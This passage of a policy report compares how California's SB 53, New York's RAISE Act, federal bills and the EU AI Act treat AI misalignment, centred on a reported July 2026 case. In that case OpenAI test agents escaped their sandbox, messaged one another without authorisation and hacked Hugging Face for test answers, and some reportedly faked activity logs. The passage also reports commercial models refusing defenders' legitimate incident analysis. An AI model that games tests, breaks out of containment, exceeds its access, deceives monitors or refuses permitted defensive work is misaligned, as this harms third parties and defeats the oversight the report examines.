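|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Probably not, because the damage is a fifth of the floor |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Possibly, depending on how the agent behaved |

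The agent's conduct fits the clause on autonomous crime, because the agent carried out a cyberattack without supervision. It also fits the clause on evading control if the agent broke out of limits that its developer had set. But the damage is too small, because the attack cost less than $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that the risk materialised anyway, since a catastrophic risk is about what might have happened. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) interpret the category as requiring the full harm, which is the more natural reading.

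The remaining possibility is deception, which must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer would probably have to report the break-in if the agent faked its activity logs to hide it from the developer's monitors, but probably not if the agent exploited a software flaw and left an accurate record. Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy for the Hugging Face break-in, partly because the financial harm was limited. A loss of $200 million would make increased risk easier to show.

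The deception category is also limited to deception of the developer, so it would not apply if a customer was running the agent and the agent deceived only that customer. SB 53 leaves "loss of control" undefined. The bipartisan Senate bill mentioned earlier is much broader. Its definition, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, includes a system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended, which would easily cover the example.

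Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has no duty to report an incident until it establishes both that the incident involved deception and that it showed increased risk, which is what reporting is meant to find out. Even then, the report needs little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies.

If the developer in the example had broken its own safety framework, it could still face a fine, but the $1 million maximum per violation is only 0.5% of the damage. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact, so the victim could also sue.

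### Models that are still inside the company

SB 53 deals with misalignment most directly in its rules on internal use. A large developer's framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The company must send Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers can submit these summaries confidentially.

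These rules apply even to models that their developers never plan to release, which the June 2026 federal order on cyber capabilities would probably not cover. But California sets no minimum standard for the assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess less rigorously, or not at all, when its duty to report depends on an assessment with no minimum requirements.

### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

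SB 53's clause on autonomous crime comes from SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 covered models acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in ways that would be a serious enough crime if done by a human. SB 53 kept this wording but replaced "limited" with "no meaningful", a harder standard to meet.

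New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with similar wording. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

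| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm floor | Mass casualties or $500 million | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
| Human role in autonomous crime | "Limited" oversight | "No meaningful human intervention" | "No meaningful" oversight, intervention or supervision |
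| Autonomous behaviour that no user requested | Reportable if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Not a category of its own |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |

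The third row makes the biggest difference to the example. Under SB 1047 or the first version of the RAISE Act, the developer would probably have had to report the $200 million break-in even without deception, because the agent did something no user had asked for and revealed a dangerous ability. Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that he believes SB 1047 would also have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

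The amended New York law has a shorter reporting deadline than California's. Its fines are lower than New York lawmakers originally proposed, and it leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts. The law firm Davis Polk notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). According to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026), the act goes further than the other two laws by requiring annual independent audits of developers' safety practices. An auditor could find weak controls on a misaligned model before it caused harm. But Arnold and Llerena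 found that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so the $200 million example would have the same result in each. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) still listed only these three states.

### Why the rules became narrower

California narrowed its clauses on both criminals and autonomous models. If misuse had crowded out misalignment, the drafts should have lost the clauses on autonomous models and kept those on criminals. SB 1047 covered a model that gave someone precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and SB 53 has no equivalent. SB 53 does have a clause on models evading control, which was not among SB 1047's critical harms.

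The only reportable incident that requires no injury or damage is also a form of misalignment, in which a model deceives its developer. Misuse has no matching category, so if a terrorist tried and failed to make a pathogen with a model, the developer would have no duty to report it under SB 53. The high harm thresholds therefore weaken oversight of both kinds of risk, but they may weaken oversight of misalignment more, because minor misbehaviour is often the best available clue to what a model might do with more power.

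The recorded objections to SB 1047 fit the view that misalignment was neglected independently better than the view that attention to misuse crowded it out. Mission Local recounts that eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", and that some technology executives dismissed them as science fiction. New York narrowed its law because Hochul and the legislature used California's as their model. No one in either account argues that misalignment should give way to more urgent work on bioweapons or hackers.

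The state laws provide less support for complementarity, because California lawmakers considered misalignment from the start. An Assembly committee's analysis presented SB 1047 as a response to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction".

### Reports and enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 was about misalignment. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its own framework required for a model with such strong hacking ability. OpenAI disputed this and called the framework's relevant wording ambiguous (Nolan, 2026). The dispute illustrates a weakness of holding companies to their own promises, since vague promises are hard to enforce.

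The incident rules have had little visible effect. An official from the emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, but doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. At the 10 August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The public can't easily check, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The emergency office must publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027.

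California has gone further by suing OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena in September and filed the lawsuit in November. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance doctrine is much older than any AI law, so if the claim succeeds, general law may cover harm from misaligned models better than the specialised statutes do.

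The state may also strengthen SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that the law's first year showed the need for more complete information about serious incidents. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published the same month, set out recommendations for wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing during training and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. These proposals would bring back parts of SB 1047, including the power to shut a model down, and would do much more about misalignment than the current law. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants a stronger law too, according to The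 Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Federal preemption

Congress could preempt, or override, all three state laws. Shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding these three.

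SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California's emergency office may let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead if that standard is at least roughly as strict. Such a replacement would preserve the existing duties on loss of control and deception.

A federal law that copied SB 53 and barred states from going further would have mixed effects on misalignment policy. Developers everywhere would have to consider models that evade control, but Illinois could lose its audits and California could lose its proposed shutdown power. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues against such a law, saying that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

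## How lawmakers responded when an AI agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how officials react to a real case of misalignment that looks like a crime. Nobody told OpenAI's models to attack the company, but they did it by hacking, so lawmakers could easily have treated it as one more cyberattack, and some described it that way. Within five months, though, members of Congress had proposed several bills on AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. None had become law by early December, and some would cover misalignment only when it takes the form of an attack on someone else.

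### What the agents did

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks measuring how well a model can exploit software flaws. To find the limits of the models' ability, it ran them without some of the safeguards that stop its released models from hacking. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how they exchanged messages and got online. A research model that the company never planned to release was responsible for most of this activity.

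Between 10 and 12 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers using previously unknown software flaws and login credentials they had found exposed online. They were looking for the answers to their own test and took some from the company's production database, as OpenAI (2026) reported in its first statement. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and made it public on 21 July.

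The break-in didn't help the agents cheat or earn them extra points. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but they had read that the grader also checks whether a model found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and that the goal was still a solution. Others refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

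The incident was a cyberattack involving stolen credentials and unauthorised access to private data, but it was caused by misalignment. OpenAI names four patterns of misaligned behaviour that contributed: reward hacking (completing a task in an unintended way to get a higher reward), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It also blames its own safeguards, because it had not extended the monitoring it used elsewhere to these tests.

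Work on misuse had mixed effects on the incident. ExploitGym, the test that led to the break-in, measures an ability that criminals would want, and OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Testing for misuse therefore created an opportunity for misalignment to cause harm. But the ordinary safeguards would have helped a great deal. OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

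Safeguards against misuse also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models refused because their guardrails could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that they could run on their own machines.

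### Five weeks from "cyber incident" to "misaligned"

Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, before anyone had traced the agents to OpenAI. The company described an attacker running an autonomous AI system, and guessed that the underlying model was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted one with public weights. That was a sensible reading of the evidence it had. It also reported the attack to law enforcement.

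In its first statement, five days later, OpenAI also focused mainly on security. It called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and mentioned alignment only in the last of five planned actions, although it already knew that its own models were responsible. In its August account, OpenAI describes the models' actions as misaligned, treats the event as a "warning shot" and warns that models are becoming capable enough that real loss of control could occur. It also expects other people to use comparable models deliberately for attacks, so the new emphasis on misalignment did not replace the concern about misuse.

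This delay matters for any law that requires quick reports. A company that had to report such an event within 15 days of discovering it would probably describe a break-in, because finding out why its model did it might take weeks longer. An agency that sorted incidents by their first report would then classify a case of misalignment as cybercrime. Requiring a follow-up report on the cause would fix this with little extra work.

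The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". If he is right, laws against deliberate hacking would hardly apply to OpenAI, and Hugging Face would need another basis for a claim.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful AI systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power. The companies it covers are those that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which is any of the following:

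- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it does something that its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million of economic damage;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

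After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to restrict the system or shut it down. A company that defied the order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The Secretary would act through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, so a body that Congress created to deal with hackers and other threats to infrastructure would take charge of misaligned AI.

The list is almost entirely about misalignment. A terrorist's use of an obedient model might fit the third item, because the developer did not intend it, but none of the four items is written to cover criminals. Only the third requires any harm. The fourth is very broad because it sets no minimum level of seriousness and is not limited to its examples of high-stakes behaviour. A model that pursued an unintended goal in a trivial task would technically have caused a loss of control. Stix and colleagues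 warned about this kind of definition because frequent false alarms would encourage sceptics.

Yet the bill might not apply to the Hugging Face break-in. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", presumably so that companies can safely provoke bad behaviour without having to report it. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test, so the company's lawyers could argue that the exclusion covers the whole episode. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents left the environment built for it. The government's reading makes more sense, but the bill's wording allows either. The sponsors could fix this by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

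The bill's text on Lieu's website is stamped the afternoon of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part in it. The clauses on unintended goals were therefore written before the incident became public, although news reports presented the bill as a response to it. The break-in brought the bill publicity, gave its sponsors an argument for it, and may have influenced when they introduced it.

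Lawmakers and the press linked the kill switch bill to both misuse and misalignment. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presented it as a response to the cybersecurity threats that advanced models pose. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, quotes Lieu as wanting clear federal authority to "shut down rogue AI models". In a later opinion piece, Lieu based his argument on the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic's models in June, over fears of catastrophic cyberattacks. He complained that officials had to improvise with a trade rule that gave them no option between inaction and a complete shutdown. Lieu thus used an episode about hacking risk to argue for a bill that is mostly about misalignment, as we would expect if attention to misuse and attention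 to misalignment are complementary.

### The September hearing on "Rogue AI"

On 4 June, seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing on frontier models. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the hearing was about how these models strengthen cyber defences and enable more sophisticated threats. On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". That title is also about security, but the attackers in it are AI agents.

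The chair, Senator Josh Hawley, was mainly worried about cyberattacks. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley was unsure AI would cause human extinction but was deeply concerned about the rise in attacks attributed to AI agents, and that he listed recent attacks on US government agencies.

Two of the witnesses talked about misalignment directly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest and now runs the AI Futures Project, told the senators that the stakes of misalignment would rise as AI became more powerful, while the ability to prevent it seemed likely to fall. He wanted companies to disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they spend on alignment and control. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, warned that capable models could learn to hide their goals to avoid being caught or shut down.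 He proposed "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees and test a model's alignment throughout its development.

These proposals would address misalignment before it hurts anyone, while most of the legal proposals at the hearing would apply after an attack. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested amending the main federal hacking statute so that victims could sue a developer or deployer when an agent commits a cyberattack. He also recommended strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for serious physical injuries or deaths connected to such an attack. The first proposal would have helped Hugging Face, but the second would not have, because nobody was hurt.

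Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act, with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents hack. The act would cover break-ins that nobody told an agent to commit, which the June executive order does not. It would not affect the developer of a model that falsified research results or secretly disabled its own monitoring, unless the model also hacked something.

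### The three proposals standing in December

By 4 December, three larger proposals were under consideration. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ a good deal in how they treat actions that no developer or user intended.

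| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised bill | Bill | Discussion draft |
| Main approach | Independent evaluation, no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Binding standards, with government evaluators inside companies |
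| Unintended model actions | Covered in the July text as loss of control | Unclear | Developer liable to third parties |
| A repeat of the Hugging Face break-in | Probably a critical safety incident under the July text | Approval rule would not reach a model that stays in the company | Developer liable for the attack |

The original U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced with Trahan among the cosponsors, borrows much of California's wording, including its references to unsupervised cyberattacks and to models that evade control. California counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act counts loss of control by itself. OpenAI would therefore probably have had a critical safety incident under the bill, even though nobody was hurt. The text doesn't define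 loss of control, which leaves a company some room to argue that an event doesn't qualify.

The same text also strengthened a provision on misuse by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons with which a model must not give dangerous help. California's list covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The text therefore increased protection against both risks, as one would expect if the two protections were complementary.

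Trahan later revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The original was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), whereas the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Trahan has also proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

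Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which independent organisations assess a model and the government must approve it before release. Hashim and colleagues describe this system without mentioning a rule on unintended actions. A regulator could presumably refuse a licence to a model that deceives its testers. But a licence for release would not cover models that a company never plans to release, such as the research model that did most of the damage in July.

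The SAFE AI Act deals with misalignment most directly. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could then seek compensation from OpenAI even if, as Delangue believed, the company meant no harm. Government evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could also require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

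The sponsors had the summer's incidents in mind when they released their outline on 19 November. In the accompanying press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that AI developers are left to regulate themselves even though their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In that sentence she attributes the hacking to the models, without mentioning human hackers.

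Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. A different bill, also called the SAFE AI Act, reached the Senate on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure. AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026) lists it as a bill to prohibit federal agencies from using certain AI models.

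### Many bills and no law

Congress proposed rules much faster than it passed them. In mid-September, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce another kill switch bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that none of these had a timetable for a vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September.

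In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other outside groups also asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, citing loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models (ARI, 2026). By early December, Congress had enacted none of the three main proposals or the Kill Switch Act. Any bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

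The FRONTIER Act's delay is poor evidence that misuse has priority over misalignment, because the bill would regulate both help with weapons and loss of control, and both parts stalled. The responses that took effect came from outside Congress. They were the voluntary White House accord, which includes a clause on models that access systems in unintended ways, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

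### How the response compares with the predictions

If attention to misuse had crowded out misalignment, we would expect officials to have treated the break-in as a problem of hackers and bad actors. In Congress, they mostly did not. The Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI Act both contain rules written specifically for unintended behaviour, and the planned act on agents that hack would punish developers for what their agents do. That planned act still fits the prediction to some extent, as does Hawley's emphasis on cyberattacks.

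The incident's own effect on attention to misalignment is harder to judge, because some lawmakers were interested before it happened. A bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 called for a plan based on tests of dangers that included weaponisation, scheming and self-replication, according to the text on congress.wiki. The Kill Switch Act's draft predates the disclosures. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is stamped the morning after OpenAI's admission, but it is too long to have been written overnight. The hearing on rogue AI, the pressure for votes, and the proposals to make developers pay for unintended actions came afterwards and did add to that interest, although other AI incidents that summer and several whistleblowers also added pressure.

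Both complementarity and independent neglect can explain this rise. The choice of CISA to handle misaligned systems and Lieu's use of the June export controls are signs of complementarity. Independent neglect also fits if lawmakers had set misalignment aside because it seemed speculative, since an attack on a real victim would remove much of that doubt. Hawley could support action on rogue agents while remaining unsure about extinction. Separating the two explanations would require a misalignment incident of similar size that involved no hacking, such as a model sabotaging a company's safety research for months. If Congress reacted as strongly to that, the fact that the July incident involved hacking would not have mattered much.

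The break-in did affect what the proposals cover. Hawley and Murphy's planned penalties would apply only to hacking, and the SAFE AI Act's liability would apply only to an action against a third party. A model that deceived only its developer would trigger neither, so the SAFE AI Act's inspections inside companies and the Kill Switch Act's clause on concealment matter more for misalignment than the liability rules that the break-in made popular.

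## Loss of control in the EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union gives loss of control the same formal rank as biological weapons and hacking. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess all three risks for their most advanced models, and the EU budgeted about as much for outside help with loss of control as for either of the others. In practice, loss of control is at a disadvantage, though attention to misuse explains little of it. The code ties risk levels to what a model can do, which works better for biological weapons and hacking, and an exemption for research may exclude the tests in which models have escaped containment.

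### Systemic risk in the Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has three features:

- It is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
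- Its impact can spread at scale along the value chain, for example from a model to the products that other firms build on it.

The definition doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so a terrorist's use of a model and a model's own conduct can both qualify. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold. According to CSET's (2025) summary of Article 55, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

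Recital 110 gives examples of the risks, which Article 55 doesn't list. Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation but don't create duties. This one mentions intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in a single clause. It then lists CBRN risks, hacking, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation, among others.

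The clause on misuse and control repeats a sentence of the Bletchley Declaration almost word for word. The EU, the United States, China and others signed the declaration in November 2023, about a month before EU negotiators agreed on the Act. Misalignment therefore entered the Act together with misuse and wasn't crowded out by it.

### Four risks that signatories must always assess

The code of practice turns some of the recital's examples into a fixed list. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires signatories to always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks.

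The code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment with human intent or values as a possible cause, along with deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. The code's definition is broader than that of Bengio and colleagues, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. For example, a model that occasionally ignored a shutdown command would raise the risk the code describes.

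The code also treats a model's propensities as sources of risk. Its list includes misalignment with human intent, harmful resistance to goal modification, collusion with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the model's position would have. An agent that breaks into a company's servers to find test answers would fit that last description, even if nobody had forbidden it to do so.

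The operative rules give propensities less weight than the list suggests. Signatories must test a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" leaves them some choice. (Affordances are features of a model's setting, such as its access to tools.) Signatories must also define measurable tiers for each of the four listed risks in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities. They may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but only for systemic risks that are not on the list.

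Because loss of control ranks equally with the other risks, it has to fit a format designed for risks that are easier to measure. As with the capability proxies in companies' own frameworks, a treacherous model and an equally able obedient one could be placed in the same tier. The company would still have to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and a careful company would give the treacherous model a much worse estimate. But the code accepts a qualitative score such as "moderate", which an outsider would struggle to prove wrong.

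The code requires signatories to test models with methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming. Signatories must also give evaluation teams enough time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks. Independent evaluators must test the model too, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

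### Models as insider threats

Some of the code's strongest protection against misalignment comes from its security rules. The code defines an insider threat as hostile operations by people, AI models or AI systems with access to sensitive resources. To prevent a model from stealing its own weights, signatories must run it in an isolated environment. They must also do background checks on certain staff and contractors and check training data for signs of tampering. A rule against theft by spies can therefore also protect against an escaping model, as complementarity predicts.

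The incident rules are also more useful for misalignment than California's. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and the breach needn't injure anyone or cause a minimum amount of damage. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face break-in to its agents on 20 July, so its deadline would have been 25 July. California's emergency office decided that the same break-in did not meet the state's threshold. *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the Act.

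The company can leave the cause out of its first report, but it then has to update the report at least every four weeks and submit a final version with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. An event like the July break-in needs this kind of follow-up report on its causes.

The public will see little of this, because signatories publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET criticised this limit for reducing outside scrutiny. The limit matters particularly for loss of control, where a company's case rests mostly on written argument.

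### Who gave loss of control equal rank

The Commission left the drafting to independent experts. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation. Two other groups covered risk assessment and governance. The chairs and vice-chairs describe nine months of work, with several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other experts.

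The first draft of the code of practice, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: hacking, CBRN, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, only four were compulsory, including loss of control. Automated AI research was no longer listed separately, though the final definition of loss of control mentions models that autonomously create or improve other models. Discrimination had moved to a list of risks for companies to consider.

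Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested the demotion of discrimination, saying the draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. Companies had different complaints. Meta, which refused to sign in July 2025, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Neither objection was mainly about loss of control.

Discrimination came off the compulsory list during drafting, while hacking, bioweapons and loss of control all stayed on it. If risks compete for limited space in a regulation, as the theory of agenda-setting holds, discrimination was displaced here by both misuse and misalignment. The final code restored some of the balance by requiring companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks.

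The choice of drafters probably did more than anything else to get loss of control onto the list. The European drafters started from a recital that already mentioned control, and at least one of them had spent years warning about loss of control. In the US Senate, by contrast, a proposal on extreme risks started from official warnings about bad actors. The Commission also put the list in a voluntary code, so no legislator had to defend loss of control as a separate item in a vote.

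### How the EU divided €9.08 million

In 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, invited bids for technical help with AI safety. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice divides the work into six lots, five of which cover particular systemic risks. The amounts below come from SamuelK's (2025) *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post by someone who works in EU procurement support. They add up to the total of €9,080,000 given in The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender*.

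| Lot | Budget | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Cyber offence | €2.0 million | 22% |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as bias | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | 12% |

Loss of control gets as much funding as CBRN and only 10% less than cyber offence. This is the clearest evidence in the EU that the equal rank these risks have in the text extends to spending. But the CBRN and cyber lots, which mostly cover misuse, together receive €3.8 million, about twice as much as loss of control. The software for testing agents should also help with misalignment, and counting all of its funding towards loss of control would raise that total to €2.88 million.

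Funding for all these risks is small. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the group that won the CBRN lot and will work on it for three years (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). If the loss-of-control contract also lasts three years, it provides about €600,000 a year, enough for a small team.

An office that wanted equal protection against CBRN risks and loss of control might also have to spend more on loss of control. FAR.AI's tasks include collecting existing CBRN evaluations and fitting them into a common framework, and it can draw on partners such as SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats. Researchers on loss of control have fewer established tests to start from, for the same reasons that misalignment thresholds are hard to set.

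### Powers and staff since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The AI Office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself (with access to the source code if necessary), and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

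Meta did not sign the code, but it is subject to the same powers. It has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has said that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information. However, it has not made the code's explicit commitment to assess loss of control every time. Meta could argue that a particular model poses no such risk, and the AI Office would have to answer on the basis of the Act itself.

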